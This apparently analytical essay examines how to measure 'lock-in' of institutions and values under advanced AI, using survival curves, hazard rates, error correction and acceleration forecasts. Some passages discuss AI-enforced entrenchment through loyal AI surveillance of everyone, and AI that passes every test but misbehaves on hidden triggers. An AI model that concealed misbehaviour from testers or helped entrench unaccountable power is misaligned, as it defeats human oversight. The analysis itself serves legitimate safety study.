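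A description can also be so specific that everything counts as permanent. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis instead of working, that afternoon is gone. Likewise, it will always be true that the coalition adopted a constitution in 2050, even if rebels abolish it in 2051. Facts about the past pass the test at every horizon and every level of confidence, so a useful lock-in claim has to be about something that could stop being true.

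The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* requires notable uncertainty beforehand, which gives some protection against descriptions that are too loose. Suppose that before 2050 there was a 1 percent chance that this constitution would be in force in 3050, and a 90 percent chance that AI would be running governments in some form. Adopting the constitution might raise those figures to 90 and 95 percent. The broad feature would still be more likely to last, but the events of 2050 would have raised its probability by only five percentage points. Someone who broadens a claim to reach a longer horizon should therefore also ask how likely the broader feature already was.

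Broad claims can also be less informative about value. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder count any source of value or disvalue as a "feature", from one headache to the future existence of human civilisation. They split a feature's value into significance, its average value per unit of time, and persistence, how long it lasts. "AI runs the government in some form" has great persistence, but it covers both kind administrators and torturers. Its significance could therefore be almost anything, and a forecast that it will last a million years gives little reason for hope or alarm.

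Gradual change makes the choice of description harder. Formation Research sets its error bounds case by case. It mentions the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, but expects the bounds will probably never be wide enough for the puzzle to arise.

Suppose courts reinterpret a random 1 percent of a constitution's articles every century. After 1,000 years about 90 percent of the articles still have their original meaning, and after 6,900 years about half do. After a million years practically none do, even without a coup or repeal. A claim that the constitution will stay locked in for a million years would have to either count a completely reinterpreted text as locked in or assume a mechanism that prevents almost all reinterpretation.

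MacAskill's suggestion about the American founders depends on wide bounds of this kind. The liberal values in the US Constitution have persisted for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", and the more modification a reader accepts, the longer the horizon they can credit to the founders.

AI might weaken the link between long horizons and broad descriptions. Rulers have always died, so anything that lasted for millennia had to be something that many generations could carry on, such as a religion. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have persisted indefinitely. The ruler, the party and the ideology would all have had the same hazard, the chance that outsiders destroyed them. The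 upper rows of the table would then have nearly the same survival probabilities as the row for values, and a narrow claim could hold for as long as a broad one. The narrow claim is a more distinctive prediction about AI than the persistence of "some AI-run order", but it is also much more demanding because it requires the copies not to drift.

A very stable arrangement may be stable in only one respect. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer, in which case their first owners could keep them indefinitely. But he does not claim that this alone would be lock-in, because ideas could still spread without any change in ownership. Finnveden and colleagues also allow for an institution that is stable against everything except certain people's decisions. If voters could amend the constitution of 2050 but nobody could abolish voting, its articles might have a hazard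 of 5 percent a year and its democratic procedure a hazard of one in a million. Whether this society is locked in for 1,000 years depends on whether the claim is about the articles or the procedure.

### Survival curves and the yes-or-no label

Whether a feature counts as locked in depends on the time horizon, the confidence required and how the feature is described. It may therefore be better to give a survival curve, which plots the feature's probability of survival over time. Readers can use the curve to reach a yes-or-no verdict for any horizon and confidence level, which they couldn't do from a single verdict.

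The label can also rank arrangements in a misleading order. Compare the constitution of 2050, with its constant hazard of 1 in 10,000, with a rival that has a 20 percent chance of collapsing in its first decade and a hazard of only 1 in 10 million a year after that. At 90 percent confidence, the original is locked in for 1,000 years and the rival is not, because its chance of lasting that long is only 80 percent. Over a million years both fail. But the rival still has a 72 percent chance of being in force by then, while the original has practically none, and the rival's expected duration is about 8 million years against 10,000. Anyone worried about the far future should worry much more about the rival, which never earns the label on any horizon of a decade or more. (If it gets through that first decade, it immediately qualifies for the next million years.)

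A curve also shows whether an arrangement's risk of failure keeps falling. Suppose a regime has a 5 percent chance of failing in its first decade, and that chance halves in every later decade. Its probability of surviving levels off at about 90.3 percent, so at 90 percent confidence it is locked in on every horizon, from ten years to a trillion. If its chance of failure instead stopped falling at 1 in 10,000 per decade, its probability of surviving would be almost the same for the first few centuries, but the regime would be practically certain to end within a few million years.

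The same distinction appears in a model from physics. *Energy-fed commitment* (2026) describes a system that settles into one of two states at random and then reinforces that state. The paper uses "structural lock-in" for the point at which reinforcement has eliminated the other stable state. Random disturbances can still push the system back. Its chance of staying in its state through a series of disturbances is the product of its chances of surviving each one. In the model's calculations, each increase of 0.1 in the strength of reinforcement cuts the chance of a reversal roughly tenfold. If reinforcement levels off, structural lock-in makes the system's lifetime "long but not infinite". The model is not evidence about governments, but it shows that someone can establish that a system has no stable alternative without knowing how long it will last.

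Some writers on AI already grade their claims by horizon. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years. For a trillion years, they say only that stability is more likely than not to be feasible if aliens do not interfere, and they give it a probability of at least 20 percent overall. These are probabilities that people could build such a society, not that an existing one would survive, but they are much more useful than just calling stability "possible".

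A full curve requires a hazard for every age, including ages far beyond anything historians have observed, and its smooth line can make guesses look like measurements. If the feature is badly described, a curve is no better than a label. For most purposes, two or three points would do. The constitution of 2050 has a 99.5 percent chance of lasting to 2100, a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million. Those three figures would settle most arguments about whether the constitution "is locked in".

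The label does have uses as shorthand. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the routes by which AI might cause lock-in, defines it as stability for centuries, millennia or longer. The post concedes that this is vague and that MacAskill's "persistent path-dependence" might be more precise, but keeps the shorter term because it is succinct and draws attention to a neglected group of bad outcomes. But another footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* reports that the term caused a lot of confusion in drafts and can lead people to underestimate how much they could achieve by changing the future's course without locking anything in. Both positions are reasonable, since a term can be useful for naming a field of research even if it is poorly suited to stating the field's results.

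Calling something "locked in" without giving a time horizon misleads least when it is about as likely to last for the longest horizon in dispute as for the shortest. Human extinction is the clearest case, because the absence of humans is about as likely to persist for a billion years as for 1,000. An AGI-run order would be another if its risk of ending in any given year had become negligible. But an arrangement like the constitution of 2050 has a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting a million, so calling it locked in without a horizon leaves out the most important fact about it.

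Some decisions are still yes-or-no. Sunstein argues that regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay to keep their options open, much as an investor might buy land with gold under it although mining would cost too much today. States deciding whether to join the coalition in 2050 would have a similar choice, since they would have to accept the whole constitution or none of it. The horizon that matters to them is the time over which they expect to learn things that might change their minds. If that is a century, a constitution with an annual hazard of 1 in 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of outlasting it, so by signing they give up almost the same option as if the constitution were built to last a trillion years.

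## Why the number of years can mislead

A duration in calendar years leaves out how much happens in those years. If AI speeds up discovery, a state that expects to need a century to find out whether its 2050 constitution suits it might need only a decade. The constitution might also have to withstand a century's worth of upheaval in that decade.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human scientists. To illustrate this, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

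Suppose a regime has a 1 percent chance of falling each year at today's pace of change. Over ten ordinary years its survival probability is exp(−0.1), or 90 percent. If those ten years contain a century of change, and the hazard rises in proportion, the survival probability is exp(−1), or 37 percent. In general it is

exp(−hA),

where *h* is the hazard at today's pace and *A* is the amount of change in the period, measured in years at today's pace.

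At ten times the pace, the yearly hazard for an ordinary constitution would rise from 2-6 percent to 20-60 percent, and its expected duration would fall to about two to five years. One decade at that pace would barely affect a very durable constitution. If its normal yearly hazard were 1 in 10,000, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would fall only from 90.5 to 89.7 percent.

The case for a compressed century rests on the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, on the trends of early 2025, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total, because models become about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. They put this into a standard economic model in which technology, *A*, grows at the rate

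αS^λ A^(−β).

Here *A* is the level of technology, not the amount of change as above, *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which they set at 2.4, allows for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. With 4 percent more researchers each year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. Research effort would have to roughly double every year to produce a century of such progress in a decade. In their conservative scenario it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which gives more than 300 years of progress. The need for experiments and laboratory equipment would slow progress, so they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, still a thousandth of the increase in that scenario.

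This model describes technology, and a regime's hazard need not rise as fast as technology improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare the faster century to the last one with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutions keep fixed schedules. The US drug regulator, for example, has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the first Covid vaccine. Leaders would also age at the usual rate. If half of the regime's 1 percent hazard comes from technological upheaval and the other half from causes that do not speed up, its chance of lasting the decade is 58 percent.

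It could also be worse than 37 percent, since leaders with less time to think make more mistakes. Politics might also speed up after all. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out that wars and shifts of power result from social processes as well as technology, and that AI could accelerate both because it thinks much faster than people do. The right multiplier for a regime's hazard therefore depends heavily on how much of the regime's and its rivals' politics AI conducts.

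### What the 2026 evidence on acceleration covers

Much of the recent debate about acceleration concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss for 13 models tested on the company's own code, and argued that tracking it is key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster.

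The steep line covers less than a year and may not describe a new normal pace. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the steep pace will end once OpenAI has caught up.

Loss also measures only part of what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Loss can therefore leave out large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3.

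Direct measures of capability also show an acceleration, but an earlier and smaller one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company sped up only once. If so, the same improvement reached the two companies at different times, and the industry as a whole has not sped up fourfold. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers suggest that models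 may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already made AI research about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still come later, and that a self-sustaining explosion in AI progress is far from inevitable.

AI is improving two to seven times faster than it did a few years ago, depending on the measure. If a regime's whole hazard rose by the same factor, its chance of lasting ten years would be between 82 and 50 percent instead of 90. But there is no good reason to think it would rise that much. Better AI must first speed up research in other fields, the results must reach people as working technology, and that technology must then unsettle governments. Improvement at predicting code is very little evidence of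 the last step. A rise in the rate at which governments fall or countries replace their constitutions would be much better evidence.

### After technological maturity

The effect of pace eventually reverses. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. At technological maturity, when society has invented essentially all major technologies, no new invention can upset a regime. The pace of invention would slow even before then, as fewer discoveries remained.

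Suppose change runs at ten times today's pace for a decade, then at five times for the next decade, and keeps halving. The first decade contains 100 years' worth of change, the second 50 and the third 25, and the total never exceeds 200. The regime with a 1 percent hazard per year of change would have these chances of survival:

| Calendar years | Constant pace | Fast at first, then slowing |
|---|---|---|
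| 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 30 | 74% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 14% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 14% |

In the right-hand column, a regime faces almost all of the danger in the first few decades. If it survived the first 30 years, it would have a 78 percent chance of surviving all the change still to come, however long that took. On these assumptions, it would be less likely to last from 2050 to 2080 than from 2080 to the year one million.

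The table counts only hazards that depend on technological change. Asteroids strike at the same rate whether or not technology changes, rulers can fight one another with existing weapons, and beliefs can shift without new technology. If such causes made up a tenth of the regime's original hazard, the regime would still face a 0.1 percent risk each year, and its chance of surviving another 1,000 years would never exceed 37 percent.

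For that reason, Finnveden and colleagues do not rely on maturity alone. They think values might stabilise by default if society also had human immortality, cheap ways of giving AI any goal, and AI systems that were equally effective whatever their goals, so that no set of values would outcompete the rest. An institution could also slow change on purpose if it feared that its AI systems' values would drift. It could halt technological progress and even philosophy so that the systems never faced a dilemma its founders had not considered. A million years under such an institution might contain less change than one year of the compressed century, so a claim about the million years is not necessarily bolder.

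### How ten years in power can become a million

A short period in power can also be the start of a very long one. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", leaders use ten secure years to arrange another 20, then 40, and so on. After *n* such terms they have ruled for

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years.

It takes 17 terms to pass a million years and 37 to pass a trillion, so making the horizon a million times longer adds only 20 terms. If each term has a 90 percent chance of success, the leaders have a 17 percent chance of passing a million years and a 2 percent chance of passing a trillion. At 99 percent per term, those chances rise to 84 and 69 percent.

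This result depends on the term doubling each time. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a dominant actor first invests enough to stay stable for a few decades, then gradually extends this to a few hundred years. That is closer to a tenfold increase than a doubling. The next table compares three ways terms might grow, all starting from ten years.

| Each new term is | Terms to pass 1 million years | Chance at 90% per term | Chance at 99% per term | Terms to pass 1 trillion years | Chance at 90% per term | Chance at 99% per term |
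|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years longer | 447 | practically 0 | 1% | about 447,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Twice as long | 17 | 17% | 84% | 37 | 2% | 69% |
| Ten times as long | 6 | 53% | 94% | 12 | 28% | 89% |

Leaders who succeed 90 percent of the time and double their terms each time do better than leaders who succeed 99 percent of the time but add only ten years each time.

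A constant chance of success per term is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because it requires the yearly hazard to halve with every term. At 99 percent, the hazard is about 1 in 1,000 a year in the first term. It must fall to about 1 in 65 million by the seventeenth term, which lasts 655,360 years, and to 1 in 68 trillion by the thirty-seventh. Anyone who uses this chain to support a claim about a trillion years needs a reason to believe the hazard would fall that low.

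For some hazards there is a good reason. Suppose accidents destroy each of a regime's data centres with a 10 percent chance per year, independently, and the regime rebuilds any lost centre before the next year begins. With three centres, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 1 in 1,000, and with eight it is 1 in 100 million. Five extra centres are enough to reduce the hazard from that of the first term to below that of the seventeenth.

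Finnveden and colleagues also argue that much of the effort needed for stability is the same however long the stability lasts. If AI makes politics very turbulent, leaders may have to build systems for enforcing treaties and vetting AI just to stay safe for the rest of their own lives. Making those systems last several orders of magnitude longer might then take little extra effort. Leaders could also put off deciding exactly which values to preserve until they had more experience. Finnveden and colleagues admit, though, that other factors might make each further gain in stability harder to achieve than the last.

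Redundancy does not help against a threat that hits every site at once. Ord's estimate of natural risks implies about one existential catastrophe per million years. If a regime could not reduce that risk, its chance of completing the fifteenth term, which lasts 163,840 years, would be at most 85 percent, and its chance of completing the seventeenth at most 52 percent. An AI civilisation could probably survive most such disasters, but a rival of equal strength would also cap the regime's chances, probably at a much lower level.

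It is also unclear why progress should come in steady doublings. In the compressed century, ten years could bring surveillance and loyal AI soldiers that no earlier ruler had, which makes the first few doublings quite plausible. Once technology stops improving, rulers get no new tools. By then they might be as stable as they could ever be, or their remaining risk of losing power might stop falling. The series 10, 20, 40 illustrates how short-term power could become long-term power and should not be read as a forecast.

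The same process can deepen a group's control as well as prolong it. The group might at first only keep itself in power and later begin to entrench laws or values. A forecast that it will hold office for ten years could be correct but leave out the more important question of how much it will control.

MacAskill thinks reformers could use this process too. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a scenario in which the country leading in AI pauses frontier development for one month, and its leaders then extend the pause after realizing they need more time. ("Viatopia" is a society on track for a near-best outcome.) A global convention could also spend a month writing a constitution that lasts a year, then renegotiate it. The deliberation might take months or thousands of years.

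A reader commenting on the EA Forum version of *Bootstrapping to viatopia* raises two objections to the parallel. The first is that rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout, whereas people who pause to reflect may change their minds, so it is less obvious why their extensions should keep getting longer. The second is that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions is itself a gradual slide into lock-in. That is true if each renewal becomes nearly automatic. If each were a real choice with an 80 percent chance of passing, the chance of 17 renewals in a row would be only about 2 percent.

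### Short arrangements with lasting effects

The effects of an arrangement can also long outlast the arrangement itself. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the Albigensian Crusade, which Pope Innocent III began in 1209 to eradicate Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars before it ended in 1229. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and this effect of a 20-year campaign has so far lasted almost seven centuries.

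The allocation of star systems could be a far more extreme case. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and robots able to build an industrial base on arrival. Suppose an international authority auctions off the galaxy's star systems between 2060 and 2065 and then dissolves. The buyers would be whoever was rich at the time, and if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, they could keep them indefinitely. They might trade some or give some away, but the eventual distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

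The authority would last only five years, too short to count as locked in even for a decade, but the ownership it created might be locked in for a billion years. Suppose this ownership has a 10 percent chance of lasting a billion years and otherwise soon stops mattering. Its expected duration is then at least 100 million years, which is 20 million times the authority's. A claim about this auction should therefore give both durations, and the authority's five years is the less important of the two.

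Defence may not stay easy. MacAskill points out that defenders' past advantages were all temporary, because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. He suggests that advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, since nobody could invent a better weapon after technological maturity. The buyers' property would then be safe only if defence were easy both at maturity and throughout the period before it. If 100 years' worth of change remained in 2065, and each year's worth had a 1 percent chance of producing a weapon that could take star systems, the buyers would have a 37 percent chance of reaching maturity with their property safe. Current technology is not encouraging for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a swarm of drones is much cheaper to build and operate than to protect against.

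Distance creates another problem for an auction. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the buyers' spacecraft would take tens of thousands of years to reach many of the stars. Buyers cannot defend a star system before they arrive, so someone has to stop rivals from ignoring the sale and launching sooner. The effect of the five-year authority would therefore depend on a second arrangement, such as an AI-enforced treaty, that lasted tens of thousands of years. A rule of "finders keepers" avoids this problem because whoever arrives first is already there to defend the place, but it favours whichever groups are most powerful when the race begins.

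An attacker might also be able to destroy a star system's industry but not capture it. Finnveden and colleagues raise both possibilities for an encounter with aliens, and conclude that the outcome would be hard to predict if either were feasible. They expect such an encounter to be billions of years away at the earliest. The danger should eventually pass, because in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will leave only the nearest few dozen galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never meet an outside rival again.

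None of this protects owners from changing their own minds, or from heirs who want something different. To prevent that, they would need to control values. Such control is a second way for a brief regime to have a lasting effect, and it works even if nothing is easy to defend. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI and that their makers will choose their preferences. A government could design a billion AI citizens to share its ideology, fall ten years later, and leave behind a population that still held that ideology and passed it on to every copy. An individual could do something similar in an afternoon by altering their own mind so that no evidence could change their religious beliefs.

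An outcome can also last for a very long time without mattering much. The Pyramids of Giza are still standing, but which pharaoh built which one makes almost no difference to how anyone lives today.

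## What evidence can support at each horizon

Claims about lock-in rest on either a track record or an understanding of how the arrangement works. The Pyramids have stood for about 4,500 years, and most people would bet on another thousand, mostly because stone wears away slowly. The 4,500 years of survival is weaker evidence than it sounds, and track records become useless well before the horizon reaches a million years.

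### How far a track record reaches

Even if no patient in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the drug might still cause it too rarely for the trial to detect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the usual way to estimate how high the risk could be, the "rule of 3". If none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients would be less than 5 percent.

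The rule also works for institutions if we count system-years instead of patients, where a system-year is one institution observed for one year. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting *T* years, an arrangement needs a yearly hazard of at most 0.105/T. A record without failures supports that only if 3/n is no higher, so it must satisfy

n ≥ 28T.

| Horizon | Failure-free system-years needed | For comparison |
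|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1,400 | A third of the age of the Pyramids |
| 1,000 years | 28,000 | Six times the age of the Pyramids |
| 1 million years | 28 million | 14 times the age of the genus *Homo* |
| 1 billion years | 28 billion | Twice the age of the universe |
| 1 trillion years | 28 trillion | 2,000 times the age of the universe |

By this standard, a pyramid's 4,500 years of survival support a forecast of only about 160 more. Even that is generous, because people chose the Pyramids as an example after seeing which ancient buildings survived. A more lenient method starts by assuming that every possible hazard rate is equally likely. After *n* years without failure, the chance of lasting another *T* years is then n/(n + T), so a 90 percent chance of lasting another million years requires nine million failure-free years instead of 28 million.

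Observing many institutions at once produces evidence faster than observing one. No AI-run governments exist yet, but a thousand of them could produce 28,000 system-years of evidence in 28 years. That evidence would support a thousand-year forecast only if the governments failed independently and faced the same hazard throughout. If a thousand governments all went 28 years without a world war, for example, that would be only 28 years of evidence about world wars.

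In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply similar reasoning to humanity's record. From the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, they infer that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* emerged, they lower this limit to 1 in 870,000. Survivorship could bias these estimates, because a species must survive a long time before it can date its own fossils, but in their simplest model of this bias the limits less than double.

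Even so, an annual hazard of 1 in 870,000 would give only a 32 percent chance of lasting a million years, so two million years of past survival are not enough to support a claim of lock-in for one million years at 90 percent confidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also stress that their limits do not cover risks our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war. Most threats to an AI-enforced constitution would be of this kind.

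### Which mechanisms seem reliable

Claims about lock-in over a million years have to rest on arguments about how an arrangement would work. The most detailed are in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al.), which argues that an AGI-based institution could preserve a record of its values, keep acting on them, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting it. The paper considers the arguments about preservation and disruption solid, and the argument about acting on the values less certain.

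Preserving values is partly a matter of storing data, and engineers know how to protect data from random damage. Suppose each copy of one bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping each year, independently of the others, and the institution resets every copy to the majority value once a year. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With nine copies, that falls to about once in 80 million years, and with 21, to about once in 30 quadrillion years. An AGI would need many more bits, but with 37 copies of each, ten trillion bits would have a better than 99 percent chance of lasting a trillion years intact. Modern error-correcting codes can do the same with much less storage.

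This is why such arguments can support claims about longer horizons than any track record could. Making the horizon a million times longer takes only about ten more copies. Finnveden and colleagues note that computation works similarly. The hardware needed per operation to keep errors equally rare grows with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ operations would take only about 20 percent more hardware for each one.

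The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every bit at once, so the institution would also need backups at many sites. Even those would not protect against a coordinated attack on all of them.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, it could defend itself against attackers by running enough loyal AI systems to have one watch every person and every other AI. They think it could afford this much control but wouldn't need it. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, and they expect the price to fall. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were very centralised.

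Storing an AI's values does not stop them from changing as the AI thinks. An AGI has to learn new facts and adapt to new problems to do its job. If its values are spread through the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning might shift them even if every computation is free of errors. Its goals also depend on concepts whose meanings can change. For example, an AGI told to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a billion copies of one person get a billion votes.

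Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this drift. The institution could restart the original AGI, give several copies the same evidence in different orders, and see whether they reach the same verdict. It could summarise a more experienced AGI's reasoning for a less experienced one and ask whether the conclusion breaks a rule that was never meant to be broken. It could also take a majority vote, which works if each copy drifts in its own direction, but if one persuasive argument changes every copy in the same way, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. An institution that feared this could forbid its AI systems from considering such arguments, but then it would never find out whether its founders had made a mistake.

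An AI might behave well in every test and badly only in situations that testers cannot create. For example, it might misbehave only after seeing the solution to a mathematical problem that is easy to check but too hard for the testers to solve. Catching such an AI would take constant supervision or tools for reading its intentions directly. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate every internal source of drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit that their arguments do not rule out every possible source of drift.

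Their confidence depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Confidence that stability is feasible | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of years on Earth | Highest | Unidentified sources of drift |
| Billions of years | Lower | Aliens; the need to leave Earth eventually |
| Trillions of years | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside; at least 20 percent | Aliens; unknown physics |

Drift matters least over millions of years, because a civilisation could last that long without growth or invention, and its AI systems would then have little to learn. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend, remains unsolved, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would need only an easier version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods because it would have no competitors.

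These are all claims about what people could build. A forecast also requires the probability that somebody powerful enough will try and the probability that they will succeed. If stability for a million years has an 80 percent chance of being feasible, a dominant coalition has a 20 percent chance of attempting it, and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of working, the forecast is 8 percent. Finnveden and colleagues discuss the likelihood only briefly. They expect coordination to be a much larger obstacle than cost, and they think it possible that almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change.

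### Doubts about competition and immortality

Karnofsky listed lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He called his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it up. His main doubt is whether competition between societies would ever stop.

He gives three reasons why it might. Whoever develops advanced AI first might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. Rival powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving one another alone. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives a similar list: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. Without at least one of them, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could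 avoid a future that competition shapes and almost nobody would have chosen.

Competition could also make the future predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which the most ambitious, aggressive and hardworking digital beings crowd out all others. No ruler or constitution would last, but the kind of being in charge might stay the same for billions of years. Evidence that competition will continue is therefore stronger evidence against the survival of a particular regime than against lock-in in general.

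The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal AI would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and yet often change their values. He adds that software does not age either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module where learning could not affect them.

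These examples are weaker than they look. Firms replace their staff, and one commenter on the review argued that firms do age because founders leave and take valuable know-how with them. Software usually rots because the machines and programs around it change, and an institution could keep its own hardware and test environment fixed. Hanson largely agrees with Finnveden and colleagues about the separate module. They do not assume that one exists, so they propose many resets and checks. Nobody has run such checks for even a century, so whether they would work for a million years is a matter of judgement.

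Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world. The only route he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which one AI improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else, and he considers this unlikely. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published three years later, argues that lock-in may not require a takeover. Several countries could each build their own AGI-enforced institutions, and two rivals could bind themselves to a treaty if they could verify that their armies' AI systems would obey it. MacAskill also thinks that a small lead could soon become decisive while growth is accelerating, even for a coalition of countries. But the treaty depends on reading an AI's intentions reliably, and a country that locked in its own institutions would still need protection from its neighbours.

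Finally, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues make the same exception. This is a good objection to claims about trillions of years, but it doesn't affect claims about millions of years.

### When the hazard itself is uncertain

A good argument can still contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake limits how confident it can make anyone. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula, in which *X* is the event and *A* means that the argument is sound:

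P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

One example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

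The formula works the same way for very high probabilities. Suppose an argument about error correction and surveillance implies that the constitution of 2050 has a yearly hazard of one in a billion, which gives it a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a million years. If the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the yearly hazard is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the chance of lasting that long drops to about 90 percent. An argument for an even lower hazard would barely raise it. Greater confidence would require making a flaw less likely, for instance by finding an independent argument for the same conclusion.

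Ten percent may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a study that found errors in about 11 percent of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. They recommend checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Value drift has no established theory to check. For error correction, the theory and calculations are sound, and the most likely flaw is in the model, which assumes that errors are independent.

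The constitution example averages two survival probabilities, one for each possible hazard. It is tempting to average the hazards first and then calculate survival, but this gives a completely different answer. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The correct survival probability is

S(T) = ½ exp(−T/1,000) + ½ exp(−T/1,000,000,000).

| Years | Survival probability | Survival at the average hazard | Chance that the hazard is the low one, if the arrangement has survived |
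|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 61% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.7% | 99.995% |
| 1 million | 50% | practically 0 | practically 100% |
| 1 billion | 18% | practically 0 | practically 100% |

The average hazard is about 1 in 2,000, which would make survival for a million years practically impossible. But half of the probability belongs to a case in which the arrangement almost certainly lasts that long. The expected duration is 500 million years, not 2,000. Over long horizons, survival depends almost entirely on how likely the lowest hazards are. (The same averaging applied to discount rates makes the lowest rates dominate the distant future.)

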